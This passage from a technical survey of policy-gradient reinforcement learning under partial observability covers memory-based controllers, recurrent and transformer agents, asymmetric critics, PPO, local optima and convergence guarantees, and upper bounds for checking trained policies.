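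Aberdeen and Baxter tested this on a problem called Heaven/Hell. The agent starts in one of two worlds with equal probability and can see its position, but not which world it is in. A signpost shows whether heaven is to the left or right of a junction. The agent has to visit the signpost, remember the direction and turn the right way at the junction. Three memory states are enough in theory, but the controllers had 20. The best policy earns a reward every 11 steps, or 0.0909 per step. A run counted as a success if it reached 0.05:

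| Method | Moves allowed from each memory state | Successful runs out of 10 | Mean reward per step | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMP (uses a model) | 3 | 10 | 0.0901 | 0.0909 |
| IState-GPOMDP | 3 | 8 | 0.0649 | 0.0909 |
| GAMP | All 20 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| IState-GPOMDP | All 20 | 0 | 0.00018 | 0.00034 |

With all moves allowed, GAMP's gradient was zero to within rounding error. GAMP has no sampling noise, so this failure comes from the shape of η, not from a lack of data.

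The table also shows how much computation a model can save. IState-GPOMDP used 10 million steps for each gradient estimate and took about three hours on 94 processors. GAMP took 34 seconds on a machine about as fast as three of those processors, so it used roughly a ten-thousandth of the computation. Exp-GPOMDP learned to visit the signpost, but a single run took more than two days on the cluster, so the paper gives no formal comparison.

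### From controllers to recurrent networks

The memory in Exp-GPOMDP is a vector that a fixed formula updates after each observation, which makes it a simple recurrent neural network. A general recurrent network learns a much richer update for its memory vector z_t, and this update can also depend on the last action.

The score of an action now depends on the network's weights through every earlier update of the memory. Exp-GPOMDP handles this by carrying derivatives forward, one for each combination of memory entry and parameter. That would be too slow for a large network. With 256 memory units and 400,000 weights, the method would update about 100 million derivatives at every step.

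Backpropagation through time avoids this by working backward. The program runs the network for a stretch of steps and stores the memory vectors. Then, starting from the last step, it uses the chain rule to find how the training objective depends on each earlier memory vector. This needs only 256 numbers per step, and the backward pass takes a small multiple of the time needed to run the network.

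Long runs would require a lot of storage, so programmers usually truncate the backward pass after a fixed number of steps, which biases the gradient. For example, suppose the memory is a single number, z_t = λz_(t−1) + w y_t, where y_t is the observation and w is a weight. If the observation is constant, truncating after L steps omits a share λ^L of the true derivative. With L = 16, that is 19 percent for λ = 0.9 and 85 percent for λ = 0.99. The memory still contains the older observations, but the truncated derivative omits the effect of w on their contribution.

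Truncating the backward pass limits how far back from an action training can learn to use observations, while the discount β limits how far ahead rewards count toward that action's credit. In a problem like Heaven/Hell, β affects whether the agent gets credit for walking to the signpost, and the length of the backward pass affects whether it learns to store what it read there.

A network's design also affects how long its memory lasts. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) computes a proposed new memory and mixes it with the old one in proportions that depend on the input. If the mix is 1 percent new memory and 99 percent old memory at each step, about 37 percent of the original memory is left after 100 steps.

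### How much depends on the implementation

Recurrent networks had a poor reputation as a general method for POMDPs, and many papers reported that specialised algorithms beat them. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) argue that poor implementation was largely to blame. They compared their own recurrent implementation with specialised methods on 21 environments from six earlier papers. It learned from less experience and reached better final results on 18 of them.

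Separate recurrent networks for the policy and the critic worked better than a shared network, which produced larger gradients and hindered learning. Including past rewards in the input raised the return by up to 30 percent in some problems. The length of the training sequences was also important. Earlier implementations had used from one step to more than 2,000, while the best versions in the paper used 64 steps or the whole episode.

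Ni and colleagues' results are good evidence that ordinary recurrent memory can work well. They are weaker evidence for the gradient estimators in the GPOMDP family, because the best results came from algorithms that reuse experience from older policies and learn the value of each action, whereas GPOMDP uses only experience from the current policy.

More surprisingly, the memory may not need much training at all. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, gave the recurrent units random weights and froze them. They trained only the layers that process the memory's output and, for images, the layers that process the input. They used GRUs and linear recurrent units (LRUs), whose memory is a fading weighted sum of past inputs. The table gives the average return with frozen memory as a share of the return with trained memory:

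| Benchmark | Frozen LRU | Frozen GRU |
|---|---|---|
| 18 memory tasks with simple observations | 101% | 89% |
| 7 robot-control settings with hidden positions or velocities | 95% | 92% |
| 4 games with image observations | 111% | 95% |

They also tested how long an agent could remember a single yes-or-no cue. The trained LRU always recalled it after 512 steps, the frozen LRU after 256, and both GRUs after 128.

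A random memory can work because different histories usually put it in different states, which the trained layers can learn to tell apart. The random sparse connections in Aberdeen and Baxter's controllers help in a similar way. However, earlier researchers found that agents with frozen GRUs failed on three tasks that involve counting or accumulating evidence. For a new problem, a frozen network is a quick first test of whether training the memory is worth the effort.

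In *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lambrechts reports that as networks learn to act well, their memory vectors come to encode the belief (the probability distribution over hidden states), even though the networks aren't trained to predict it.

### Transformers and the problem of measuring memory

A transformer keeps a window of past inputs and learns which of them to use for the current decision, rather than updating a memory step by step. Information from early in the window can reach the decision directly, without surviving hundreds of updates, but anything outside the window is normally lost.

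*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared a recurrent network, a transformer, and a recurrent network with an extra training signal designed for hidden states. The tasks included mazes, visual robot control and the game Battleship, with 30 runs per setting. All three methods did better than agents without memory and worse than agents that received more information about the state. The results do not establish that one kind of memory is best overall. One of the three mazes was too hard for every method, partly because the agent rarely found the reward.

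An agent with memory can score higher for reasons other than its memory. On some robot-control tasks with hidden velocities, recurrent agents did better than memoryless agents that could see the full state. Memory cannot explain that advantage, since the full state already contains everything relevant. Tao and colleagues therefore recommend tasks where giving the same kind of agent more information clearly improves its score. In Battleship, for example, an agent may see only whether its last shot hit, or a grid of all its past hits and misses. The difference between the scores in these two versions shows how much a good memory could add.

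*Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Ni and others, which found that transformers help agents remember but do not help them learn which past actions led to a reward (credit assignment). When an agent fails on a long task, it is therefore worth testing the two abilities separately. If the agent still fails when the observation includes the information it would otherwise have to remember, a longer context window is unlikely to help.

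### What a baseline may depend on

Adding memory does not reduce the noise in the gradient estimate, so a baseline is still useful. A constant baseline adds no bias because the scores average to zero. The same holds for a baseline that depends on anything determined before the agent draws its action, including the whole history and the hidden state. The baseline can use the hidden state even though the agent cannot see it, because only the training program uses the baseline. A baseline that depends on the action would generally add bias, since its product with the score would no longer average to zero.

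A critic usually does more than provide a baseline. Let V(h) be the expected discounted reward after history h. An actor-critic method trains a network to estimate V and multiplies each action's score by the temporal-difference error

δ = r + γV(next history) − V(current history).

The last term is a baseline, so it adds no bias even if it is inaccurate. The middle term replaces all the later rewards with the critic's estimate. This greatly reduces the noise, but errors in the estimate can bias the gradient.

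Many programs compromise by adding up several errors, δ_t + γλδ_(t+1) + (γλ)²δ_(t+2) + …, with a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0 the estimate relies on the critic after one step. With λ = 1 the critic's later estimates cancel and only the baseline remains. (This λ is unrelated to the memory's decay factor.)

### Why an observation has no single value

When the state is hidden, the critic generally needs more than the current observation as input. Suppose the corridor robot turns left with probability 0.8 and the discount is 0.9. The value of being in the north corridor is then 2.78, and that of being in the south corridor is 2.04. A robot that has just left the dock is equally likely to be in either, so the observation "corridor" has a value of 2.41. If the robot has just tried a left turn and failed, it must be in the south corridor, and the same observation has a value of 2.04. After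 a failed right turn, the value is 2.78.

Averaging over the long run gives 2.19, because the robot spends most of its corridor time in the south. Temporal-difference learning settles on 2.24 instead, because it treats "corridor" as a state. It also estimates the dock at 3.01, when the correct value is 3.17. The equation that links each value to the next assumes the Markov property, which observations lack. Sinha and Mahajan point out that windows and other imperfect summaries of the past have the same problem.

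Azizzadenesheli, Yue and Anandkumar (2018), in *Policy Gradient in Partially Observable Environments*, address this for memoryless policies by changing the advantage function. In an MDP, the advantage of an action is how much more reward it brings than the policy's average action in the same state. Their POMDP version depends on three consecutive steps instead of one state and action. They use it to extend several standard policy-gradient algorithms to problems with hidden states.

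### A critic that sees the state

Many agents learn in a simulator, where the true state is available. An asymmetric critic can use this state during training because only the policy has to work without it later. However, a critic given only the state can cause policy updates in the wrong direction.

Suppose an agent can read a sign, for a penalty of 0.2, or skip it before it reaches a fork. If it has read the sign, it takes the correct branch and gets a reward of 1. Otherwise it guesses and gets the reward half the time. Reading the sign raises its expected reward by 1 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3.

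The state at the fork includes the prize's location but not whether the agent has read the sign, so a state-only critic gives the fork the same value in both cases. If the estimate relies on the critic after one step, reading appears worse by 0.2, the penalty for reading, and training makes it less likely. A critic that takes both the history and the state as input gives the fork a value of 1 after reading and 0.5 after skipping, so the estimate correctly favors reading by 0.3 after the penalty.

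Adding up several errors reduces the problem. If the prize comes k steps after the decision to read and there is no discount, the estimated benefit of reading is 0.5λ^k − 0.2. With λ = 0.95, the estimate is 0.275 at k = 1, which is close to the true value, but it is negative from k = 18 onwards. Training with a state-only critic can therefore still make an agent less likely to gather information that it will need much later.

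*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) proves that the problem is general. If the policy uses memory, the value of a state usually has no fixed definition, because it depends on which histories led there, and their mix changes over time. Even when the value is well defined, it is generally biased. Two histories can give the same belief but lead the agent to act differently, and a state-only critic has to give them the same value on average. A critic that takes both the history and the state as input gives the correct value on average for every history.

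They compared critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs each. The state-only critic failed completely on four tasks, learned slowly and imperfectly on two, and was competitive on one. On the remaining task, its performance collapsed during training. The critic with both inputs was among the best on all eight. On two versions of Heaven/Hell, it was the only one that learned to solve the task.

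Baisero and Amato suggest that seeing the state helps the critic by giving it a hint, even though the policy gradient needs only the value of the history and the state therefore adds nothing in principle. A critic that sees only the history has to learn how past observations relate to the present situation. A critic that also sees the state gets an example of what the history implies.

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) gives a more formal reason. It studies critics that are weighted sums of features and policies that update their memory by a fixed rule. If the critic's only input is the agent's memory, the bound on its error includes a term for the difference between the belief based on the full history and the belief based on the memory alone. Adding the state to the critic's input removes this term. It can also make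 another error larger, because the advantage then varies with the hidden state, and the policy's features may not fit that variation well. The theorem compares upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that adding the state always speeds up learning.

### Reusing the policy's memory

A critic that sees the full history usually needs its own recurrent network, which adds computation and must also learn to summarize the past. In *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) prove that this second network is unnecessary. The critic can use the true state and the policy's memory instead, and the gradient remains unbiased if the critic's values are exact.

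The proof uses the same idea as the larger Markov chain for finite-state controllers. The memory determines the probabilities of the next action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and observation. The network computes its next memory from the current memory, the action and the observation. Once the current state and memory are known, the earlier history therefore adds no information about the future. Knowing the memory alone is not enough, because the same memory can occur in different hidden states.

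The researchers tested this on a simulated drone that has to catch another drone using a camera. In one arena the view was open, and in the other a wall could hide the target. They trained each critic 20 times in each arena:

| What the critic saw | Open arena | Arena with a wall |
|---|---|---|
| State and policy's memory | Among the best | Best by a small margin |
| State and its own memory of the history | Lower return, more varied results | Slower to learn |
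| State only | Among the best | Slightly lower return |
| State, current observation and last action | Failed | Failed |

The state-only critic did well here despite its bias. In the open arena, the target is visible whenever it is in the camera's field of view, so the state reveals most of what the agent knows. Training also used λ = 0.95, which reduces the effect of errors in the critic. Biased critics seem most harmful in tasks like Heaven/Hell, where the agent must seek out information and use it much later.

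### Proximal policy optimisation

Louette and colleagues trained their drone with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and others introduced in 2017. The basic gradient estimate is valid only for the policy that collected the data, so a simple method would have to discard its data after every update. PPO takes several steps on the same data but removes the incentive to move too far. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be the estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

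min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. At the start ρ is 1, and the gradient is the familiar product of score and advantage. With ε = 0.2, an action that had probability 0.5 and a positive advantage gets no further encouragement once its probability exceeds 0.6. If its advantage is negative, the discouragement stops below 0.4. This doesn't strictly limit the change, because updates for other observations can still shift the same probability. The drone experiments ran 512 simulations in parallel for 32 steps at a time, which gave 16,384 steps of data, and made eight passes over them before collecting more. The backward pass through the recurrent network covered 16 steps, or about two thirds of a second of flight.

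### Large-scale use

Critics given more information than the policy have contributed to several prominent results. Lambrechts and colleagues list the magnetic control of plasma in a fusion reactor (2022), human champion-level drone racing (2023) and superhuman driving from camera images in the video game Gran Turismo (2024). These results do not show that a state-only critic is safe in general. In drone racing, for example, the next gate rarely leaves the camera's view, so the agent has little to remember.

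These methods need a simulator or extra sensors during training. Often the designer has only some of the hidden information, such as the position of one object. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026), a paper on agents that learn a model of their surroundings, describes recent work that extends asymmetric critics to this case. According to the same paper, nobody has yet explained in detail why extra information helps when an agent uses it to learn such a model instead of a critic.

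The POMDP framework also fits language models that use software tools. The hidden state includes the files and programs on the computer, and each tool's output is an observation. The model's context window is its memory, so an observation that drops out of the window is lost unless the model has written it down.

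## What gradient ascent is guaranteed to reach

Gradient ascent stops at a stationary point, where no small permitted change to the parameters raises the reward to first order. The policy there may be the best in its class or only a local optimum with lower reward. These worse local optima don't exist when the agent sees the state and has separate action probabilities for every state, but they often do when the state is hidden. Gradient ascent can then reach them even if the gradient is computed exactly rather than estimated.

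### Why a visible state leaves no false peaks

Even in a small MDP, reward is not a concave function of the policy, so the general theory of gradient ascent guarantees only a stationary point. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that exact gradient ascent on discounted reward still reaches the global optimum if the policy is a table with separate action probabilities for each state, training episodes have some chance of starting in every state, and the steps are small enough.

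The reason is similar to the argument for policy iteration. If a policy is not optimal, there is some state where taking a different action once and then returning to the old policy would increase the expected return. Since that state has its own action probabilities, the agent can take the better action slightly more often there and change nothing elsewhere. The resulting slope of the expected return is proportional to the action's advantage and to how often the agent visits the state. Both are positive, so the policy is not a stationary point.

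Agarwal and colleagues turn this into an inequality:

shortfall from the optimum ≤ (D / (1 − γ)) × (largest first-order gain from moving towards any other policy).

D is the share of discounted time that an optimal policy spends in a state divided by the probability that training starts there, maximized over all states. If training never starts in a state that the optimal policy visits, D is infinite and the inequality gives no useful bound.

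This can matter a great deal in practice. In one of their examples, the agent starts at one end of a chain and finds a reward only at the other end. If it chooses the correct action out of four with probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4), where H + 2 is the number of states. With H = 100 this bound is about 10⁻¹², although the policy's discounted reward is at least 12 below the best possible. A computer could hardly distinguish such a gradient from zero, even though there is no false peak here.

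The number of steps also depends on how the ascent moves. These are upper bounds for coming within ε of the optimum, with an example for 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and D at its lowest possible value, 1:

| Method, with exact gradients | Bound on the number of steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the probabilities directly | 64γ\|S\|\|A\|D² / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²) | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Softmax parameters | Converges, but with no stated rate | |
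| Softmax with a penalty on small probabilities | 320\|S\|²\|A\|²D² / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²) | 3 × 10²² |
| Natural gradient with softmax parameters | 2 / ((1 − γ)²ε) | 20,000 |

A softmax policy makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its parameter. The first and third bounds are probably very loose, but the natural gradient does fix a problem with the ordinary softmax gradient, which shrinks when an action is rare or the agent seldom visits the state. It cancels this effect by rescaling each step according to how much the parameters change the policy's probabilities. With a full table of parameters, it multiplies each action's probability by exp(cA), where A is the action's advantage and c is a constant, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This update needs accurate advantages in every state, so an agent that learns from experience still has to explore.

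*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) replaces the requirement of a full table with a weaker condition called closure under policy improvement, which means that for any policy in the class, the class also contains the policy that a round of policy iteration would produce. If the one-step improvement problem also has no suboptimal stationary points, and the starting states used in training cover the states that matter, every stationary point is optimal. Linear policies satisfy the closure condition in control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and threshold rules satisfy it in some problems about when to stop.

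### How a shared observation creates a trap

Hidden states break closure, because policy improvement may call for different actions in situations that look the same to the agent. Suppose an agent chooses A or B twice and receives the same observation both times. Choosing A twice pays 1, choosing B twice pays 0.8, and a mixture pays nothing. A memoryless policy that chooses A with probability p has an expected return of

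p² + 0.8(1 − p)².

The slope is 3.6p − 1.6, which is negative below p = 4/9 and positive above it. Gradient ascent that starts below 4/9 therefore ends at p = 0, where the return is 0.8, although the return at p = 1 is 1. Running it longer or estimating the gradient more accurately would not help.

Near p = 0, policy improvement would produce a policy that chooses B first and then repeats whatever it chose. A policy with one probability for both steps cannot do that.

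Now let the agent see its first choice. It has three probabilities of choosing A: p at the start, a after an A and b after a B. The return is

pa + 0.8(1 − p)(1 − b),

and the class is closed. Suppose a tenth of the training episodes start just after an A and another tenth just after a B. Then a always has a positive slope and b a negative one until they reach 1 and 0. After that the slope for p is positive as well, so the ascent ends at the best policy.

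The extra starting points are essential. Without them, the slope for a is p. If all three probabilities start at 0.3 and the steps are small, p falls to zero when a has risen only to about 0.44. The agent then never reaches the situation after an A, so a stops changing and the return stays at 0.8.

Giving the agent a clock instead does not remove the trap. If the agent chooses A with probability p₁ at the first step and p₂ at the second, the return is p₁p₂ + 0.8(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), and both slopes are −0.8 when the agent always chooses B. Bhandari and Russo have a theorem for tasks with a fixed number of steps that does not need closure, but it requires the class to contain a policy that is optimal from every state. This class has no such policy, because "always A" is the best policy from the start but is wrong once the agent has chosen B.

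Tasks with no last step have the same problem. In an example by Bhandari and Russo, an agent moves between a left and a right state. Staying on the left costs 1, staying on the right costs nothing, and switching costs 2. The agent chooses "right" with the same probability θ in both states. This class includes the best possible policy, θ = 1, but ascent from a small θ ends at θ = 0. With γ = 0.8 and a 60 percent chance of starting on the left, this happens when the initial θ is below about 0.32, and the resulting policy has a discounted cost of 5.4 instead of 1.2.

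In *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, DeWeese and Qu (2026) attribute this to short-sightedness. If an action has a tiny probability, the probability of taking it twice is that number squared, which adds almost nothing to the gradient. The gradient therefore measures the effect of trying "right" once and then returning to "left", which requires two switches and gains nothing.

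DeWeese and Qu avoid the trap by drawing a deterministic policy at random and keeping it for k steps before drawing again. In the two-step example with k = 2, the agent chooses either A twice or B twice, so the return becomes p + 0.8(1 − p). This always rises with p, so the trap disappears. They prove that the remaining gap to the best deterministic policy in the class shrinks exponentially as k grows.

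That is a modest target when the best policy needs randomness, as it does for the corridor robot. The theorem also allows every probability distribution over the deterministic policies. A memoryless agent has |A|^|O| deterministic policies, so the search can still be enormous, as expected for an NP-hard problem.

### How many places the ascent can stop

The number of points where gradient ascent can get stuck depends on how many states share an observation. Müller and Montúfar showed that discounted reward is a ratio of two polynomials. When only the response to one observation varies, the number of states that share that observation limits the degree of these polynomials.

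The limit follows from the linear equations for the time spent in each state. Cramer's rule gives their solution as a ratio of determinants of matrices based on I − γP. Each row of I − γP corresponds to one state, and the action probabilities for observation y appear only in the rows of states that can produce y. A determinant is a sum of products with one entry from each row, so each product contains at most one of those probabilities per such row.

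In the left-right example, two states share an observation, so the degree can be 2. The cost is quadratic in θ, with a local minimum at each end of θ's range.

For an agent that has two actions and always gets the same observation, Müller and Montúfar prove that the discounted reward, as a function of the probability of choosing the first action, has at most |S| stationary points strictly between 0 and 1, plus the two endpoints. The result excludes finely tuned coincidences in the rewards and transition probabilities. They also give examples with strict local maxima at both endpoints and several stationary points in between.

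Their general bound on the number of stationary points covers policies with several observations. Suppose there are two states, two actions and two noisy observations, so a policy is a point in a square. If the observation probabilities form an invertible matrix and every policy visits every state, there are no stationary points inside the square. Each edge, where the action after one observation is fixed, has at most two stationary points between its corners. Gradient ascent must then end at a policy that is deterministic after at least one of the observations. In larger problems the bound can grow exponentially with the number of observations. The actual number of stationary points may be lower, and the bound counts local minima and saddle points as well as local maxima.

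*The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in POMDPs* (Anderson and Montúfar, 2026) studies the same problem through the list of values that a policy gives to each state. In an MDP, changing the policy in a single state moves this list along a straight line. When states share an observation, the set of possible lists has curved boundaries, and some peaks are isolated. Whether such a peak exists can depend on where the agent starts. In the two-step example with one shared probability, the trap disappears if more than 62 percent of training episodes start just after an A.

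### Improving one time step at a time

Gradient ascent has a rival in the method of *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, which improves a deterministic policy with a clock one time step at a time. To improve step t, the algorithm needs two things: the probability of each hidden state at that step, which depends on the earlier tables, and the value Q_t(i, u) of taking action u in state i, which depends on the later ones. It combines them into a value for each observation y and action u,

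Q̄_t(y, u) = Σ_i Pr(state i at step t | y) Q_t(i, u),

and selects the best action for each observation.

While the other tables stay fixed, the actions at step t cannot affect earlier rewards or the chance of each observation at that step. Choosing the action with the highest Q̄_t for each observation therefore never lowers the expected total reward.

Like gradient ascent, the algorithm can stop at a local optimum. In the two-step example, "B, then B" is a local optimum because changing either action alone lowers the return from 0.8 to 0. The result can depend on the order of updates. Starting from "A, then B", updating the first step gives "B, then B" and a return of 0.8, while updating the second gives "A, then A" and a return of 1.

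The tests used randomly generated problems. The gradient method had softmax parameters and an exact gradient, and chose its step length by a line search. In the first two rows, an improvement means a change to the actions at one time step, and each gradient step counts as one improvement for every time step:

| States | Actions | Observations | Steps | Memoryless policy iteration | Policy gradient |
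|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 6 | Global optimum after 11 improvements | Same policy, after more improvements |
| 40 | 10 | 20 | 20 | Local optimum after 45 improvements | Very close to the same policy after 400 |
| 200 | 50 | 50 | 20 | Return of 11.588 in 0.7 seconds | Same return in 516 seconds |
| 500 | 100 | 100 | 50 | Local optimum in 15 seconds | Not reported |

The first problem has about 16.8 million deterministic policies, few enough for an exhaustive search to confirm the optimum. The second has 10⁴⁰⁰, so nobody knows how good its local optimum is.

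In another series with 20 states, 5 steps, and 2 to 10 actions and observations, the two methods' returns differed by at most 0.0001. Müller and Montúfar's polynomial method came within 0.006 of those returns but was slower than memoryless policy iteration.

In these tests, memoryless policy iteration was therefore faster than gradient ascent, by a factor of more than 700 in the third problem, but it did not find better policies. Part of the speedup probably comes from the use of softmax policies in gradient ascent, since their gradients become small as the policy approaches a deterministic one. A natural gradient might have narrowed the gap. Random problems may also have fewer poor local optima than tasks where the agent has to coordinate actions far apart in time. When the model is known, the number of steps is fixed and the policy may depend on the time step, memoryless policy iteration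 is still the better method to try first.

The advantage is smaller without a model. In a test with 5 states, 5 actions, 5 observations and 10 steps, each method collected 5,000 episodes per iteration. A version of memoryless policy iteration that could record the hidden state during training, as a simulator allows, performed best. It can reuse one set of data to improve the policy at every time step. A version that saw only observations had to collect new data after improving each step, so it needed about ten iterations to reach comparable results. REINFORCE produced a stochastic policy of similar quality. These results are averages over only five runs.

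### What recent convergence theorems assume

Several recent papers prove that policy-gradient methods can come close to the best policy with full memory. They mostly do this by approximately restoring the policy class's closure under policy improvement. If the agent treats its last ℓ actions and observations as the state, and has separate action probabilities for each such window, policy improvement stays within the class. The remaining question is how much the agent loses by ignoring everything before the window.

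*Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2025) assumes uniform filter stability, which means that any action and observation shrinks the distance between two different beliefs by at least a fixed fraction ρ. The agent therefore forgets old information at a steady rate, and the loss from using a window shrinks exponentially with its length ℓ.

For critics that are weighted sums of features, they also limit the error that temporal-difference learning makes when it treats a window as a state. Their algorithm alternates between ordinary temporal-difference learning and small policy updates.

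Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs*, extend this approach to critics that are neural networks. They need a slightly weaker form of filter stability, in which any two histories with the same window must lead to beliefs within (1 − ρ)^ℓ of each other. The optimal values with full memory and with the window model then differ by at most

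2 r_max (1 − ρ)^ℓ / (1 − γ)²,

where r_max is the largest reward. With r_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and ρ = 0.2, the window has to cover 30 steps before this bound falls below 1, compared with a maximum total reward of 20. Even with two actions and two observations there are about 10¹⁸ such windows, so a table is out of the question and the agent has to generalise between them.

Huang and colleagues prove that the total shortfall from the optimal POMDP value grows more slowly than the number of policy updates, so the average shortfall tends to zero. Their bound has separate terms for the errors of the critic, the window and the policy updates. A window of fixed length leaves a fixed error in such a bound, so the window must also grow for the average shortfall to tend to zero. The proof also assumes that the training data adequately cover the situations an optimal policy would meet, which is the same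 kind of condition as a finite D in an MDP.

Some of the simplest memory problems do not satisfy filter stability. In the tiger problem, listening never moves the tiger, so the beliefs of an agent certain it is on the left and one certain it is on the right stay equally far apart after any sound. The weaker condition also fails there, because a long series of sounds from one side still matters after a window of evenly mixed sounds. It fails in Heaven/Hell too, where the agent may have read the signpost long before the window begins. The theorems apply best to problems where old observations soon stop mattering, such as tracking a moving object with a noisy sensor.

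*Finite-Time Analysis of Natural Actor-Critic for POMDPs* (2022) studies natural gradients for finite-state controllers without assuming that the critic's features can represent the true values. It separates the error caused by the controller's imperfect summary of the past from the error caused by the critic. According to Anjarlekar and colleagues, the 2022 paper's critic uses a multi-step form of temporal-difference learning that takes more computation than the ordinary form.

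*Recurrent Natural Policy Gradient for POMDPs* (2024) replaces the controller with a recurrent network. As Huang and colleagues point out, the analysis assumes that training samples are drawn independently from the situations the policy visits. Consecutive steps of a run are strongly related, so the theorem does not directly cover an agent that learns from one long run.

When several agents learn together, a proven guarantee may still not ensure the best joint policy. Yang and Doan (2026), in *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, study agents whose interests align closely enough that a single function tracks what each gains by changing its own policy. Each agent has finite memory and follows a natural gradient. After T updates, the average amount any agent could gain by changing its policy alone is at most a term that shrinks as 1/√T,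 plus an error from the limited memory.

Policies form a Nash equilibrium if no agent can increase its return by changing only its own policy. The two-step example becomes a two-agent game if each agent makes one of the choices without seeing the other's. "Both choose B" is an equilibrium with a return of 0.8, so gradient ascent can end in this trap without contradicting the theorem.

The memory error can also be very large. In one example, two agents share a function with values between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, every memory situation has a visiting share of at least 10 percent, and each agent chooses its best action with a probability of at least 50 percent. If the memory distorts beliefs by only 0.01, the formula gives an error of about 98, although no agent could gain more than 10.

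The proof assumes exact advantages. In their experiments, Yang and Doan used neural networks and a related algorithm, and found that agents with memory did better than agents that used only the current observation. These results support using memory but do not test the bound.

### Reducing the risk of a poor peak

The simplest safeguard is to run the ascent from several random starting points and keep the best result. In the two-step example, a single run with the starting value of p drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 ends at the suboptimal policy with probability 4/9, but the probability that five independent runs all end there is less than 2 percent.

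Restarts work less well when a problem contains many traps. Suppose an agent faces ten separate copies of the two-step task, each with its own observation. A random start avoids all ten traps with probability (5/9)¹⁰, or about 0.3 percent, so finding the best policy would take about 350 runs on average.

With a model, a designer can instead search one observation at a time. They hold the rest of the policy fixed, evaluate the reward over the whole range of that observation's action probabilities, and move to the highest point, even if the reward dips on the way. With two actions and k states that can produce the observation, the reward is a ratio of polynomials of degree at most k, so 2k + 1 exact evaluations are normally enough to determine the entire curve. This search would solve all ten copies in one pass, but it can miss an improvement that requires changing the responses to two observations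 together.

The starting policy matters too. Equal action probabilities are a sensible first choice for a memoryless policy, and they lead to the best policy in both the two-step and the left-right examples. But a controller with memory that starts from equal probabilities would never learn to use its memory.

A penalty on small probabilities can stop a policy from becoming deterministic too early. In the two-step example, adding 0.3 × [log p + log(1 − p)] to the return leaves a single peak at about p = 0.83. If the designer then gradually removes the penalty, the ascent continues to p = 1. A weak penalty would leave the worse peak in place, and in other problems a strong one could favour the wrong peak.

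When a simulator is available, it also helps to start some episodes in situations the current policy rarely reaches. If many restarts still end at the same low reward, the policy class may be the problem. An easy way to test this is to add the last action to the observation, which in the two-step example gives the agent the information it was missing.

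## Checking a trained policy against exact solutions and bounds

Gradient ascent produces a policy but does not estimate how much better another policy could be. A designer can check this by comparing the policy's reward with an upper bound on the reward of any policy. If the two are close, the policy is nearly optimal. Comparing the policy's reward with that of a good memoryless policy also shows how much the agent gains from its memory.

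### Measuring the reward

To estimate a policy's expected discounted reward, the designer runs many simulated episodes and averages their discounted totals. The standard error is the standard deviation of the totals divided by the square root of the number of episodes, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the average. An episode can stop once the remaining steps are discounted so heavily that they barely affect the total. With γ = 0.95, the steps after the 90th have about 1 percent of the total discount weight.

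One long run is enough to estimate average reward, but rewards at nearby steps are correlated, so treating them as independent usually underestimates the error. A common remedy is to split the run into blocks much longer than the mixing time and compute the standard error from the block averages. If a robot reaches its goal every 27 steps on average, and the standard deviation of the time between goals is about equal to the mean, then measuring its average reward with a standard error of 1 percent takes about 10,000 goals, or 270,000 steps. Linear algebra gives the exact average reward without simulation if the policy is a finite-state controller and the model is known.

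Measuring how much a policy's cost varies between training runs requires repeating the training, because even a precise measurement of one policy gives little information about the next. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained nine algorithms ten times each on inspection and repair problems. On one problem, an actor-critic algorithm produced policies with costs from 57.9 to 222.2, although 100,000 simulated episodes had measured the best policy's cost to within about 0.1.

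Designers who use the best policy from several runs should report how many runs they made. They should also measure that policy again on new episodes, because the best of several noisy measurements tends to overstate the policy's true performance.

### Upper bounds from extra information

Extra information cannot lower the best achievable reward, because the agent can ignore it. The best achievable reward in a version of the problem where the agent learns more about the state is therefore an upper bound for the original problem.

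The simplest such bound assumes that the state is visible. At belief b, the bound is Σ_i b(i) V(i), where V(i) is the value of state i computed by policy iteration.

A tighter bound, called QMDP, comes from assuming that the agent chooses its current action without seeing the state but sees every later state. The value of action u in state i is then

Q(i, u) = r(i, u) + γ Σ_j p_ij(u) max_u′ Q(j, u′),

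and the bound is the largest value of Σ_i b(i) Q(i, u) over all actions u.

The fast informed bound (FIB) comes from revealing each state one step late:

F(i, u) = r(i, u) + γ Σ_y max_u′ Σ_j p_ij(u) ν_y(j) F(j, u′).

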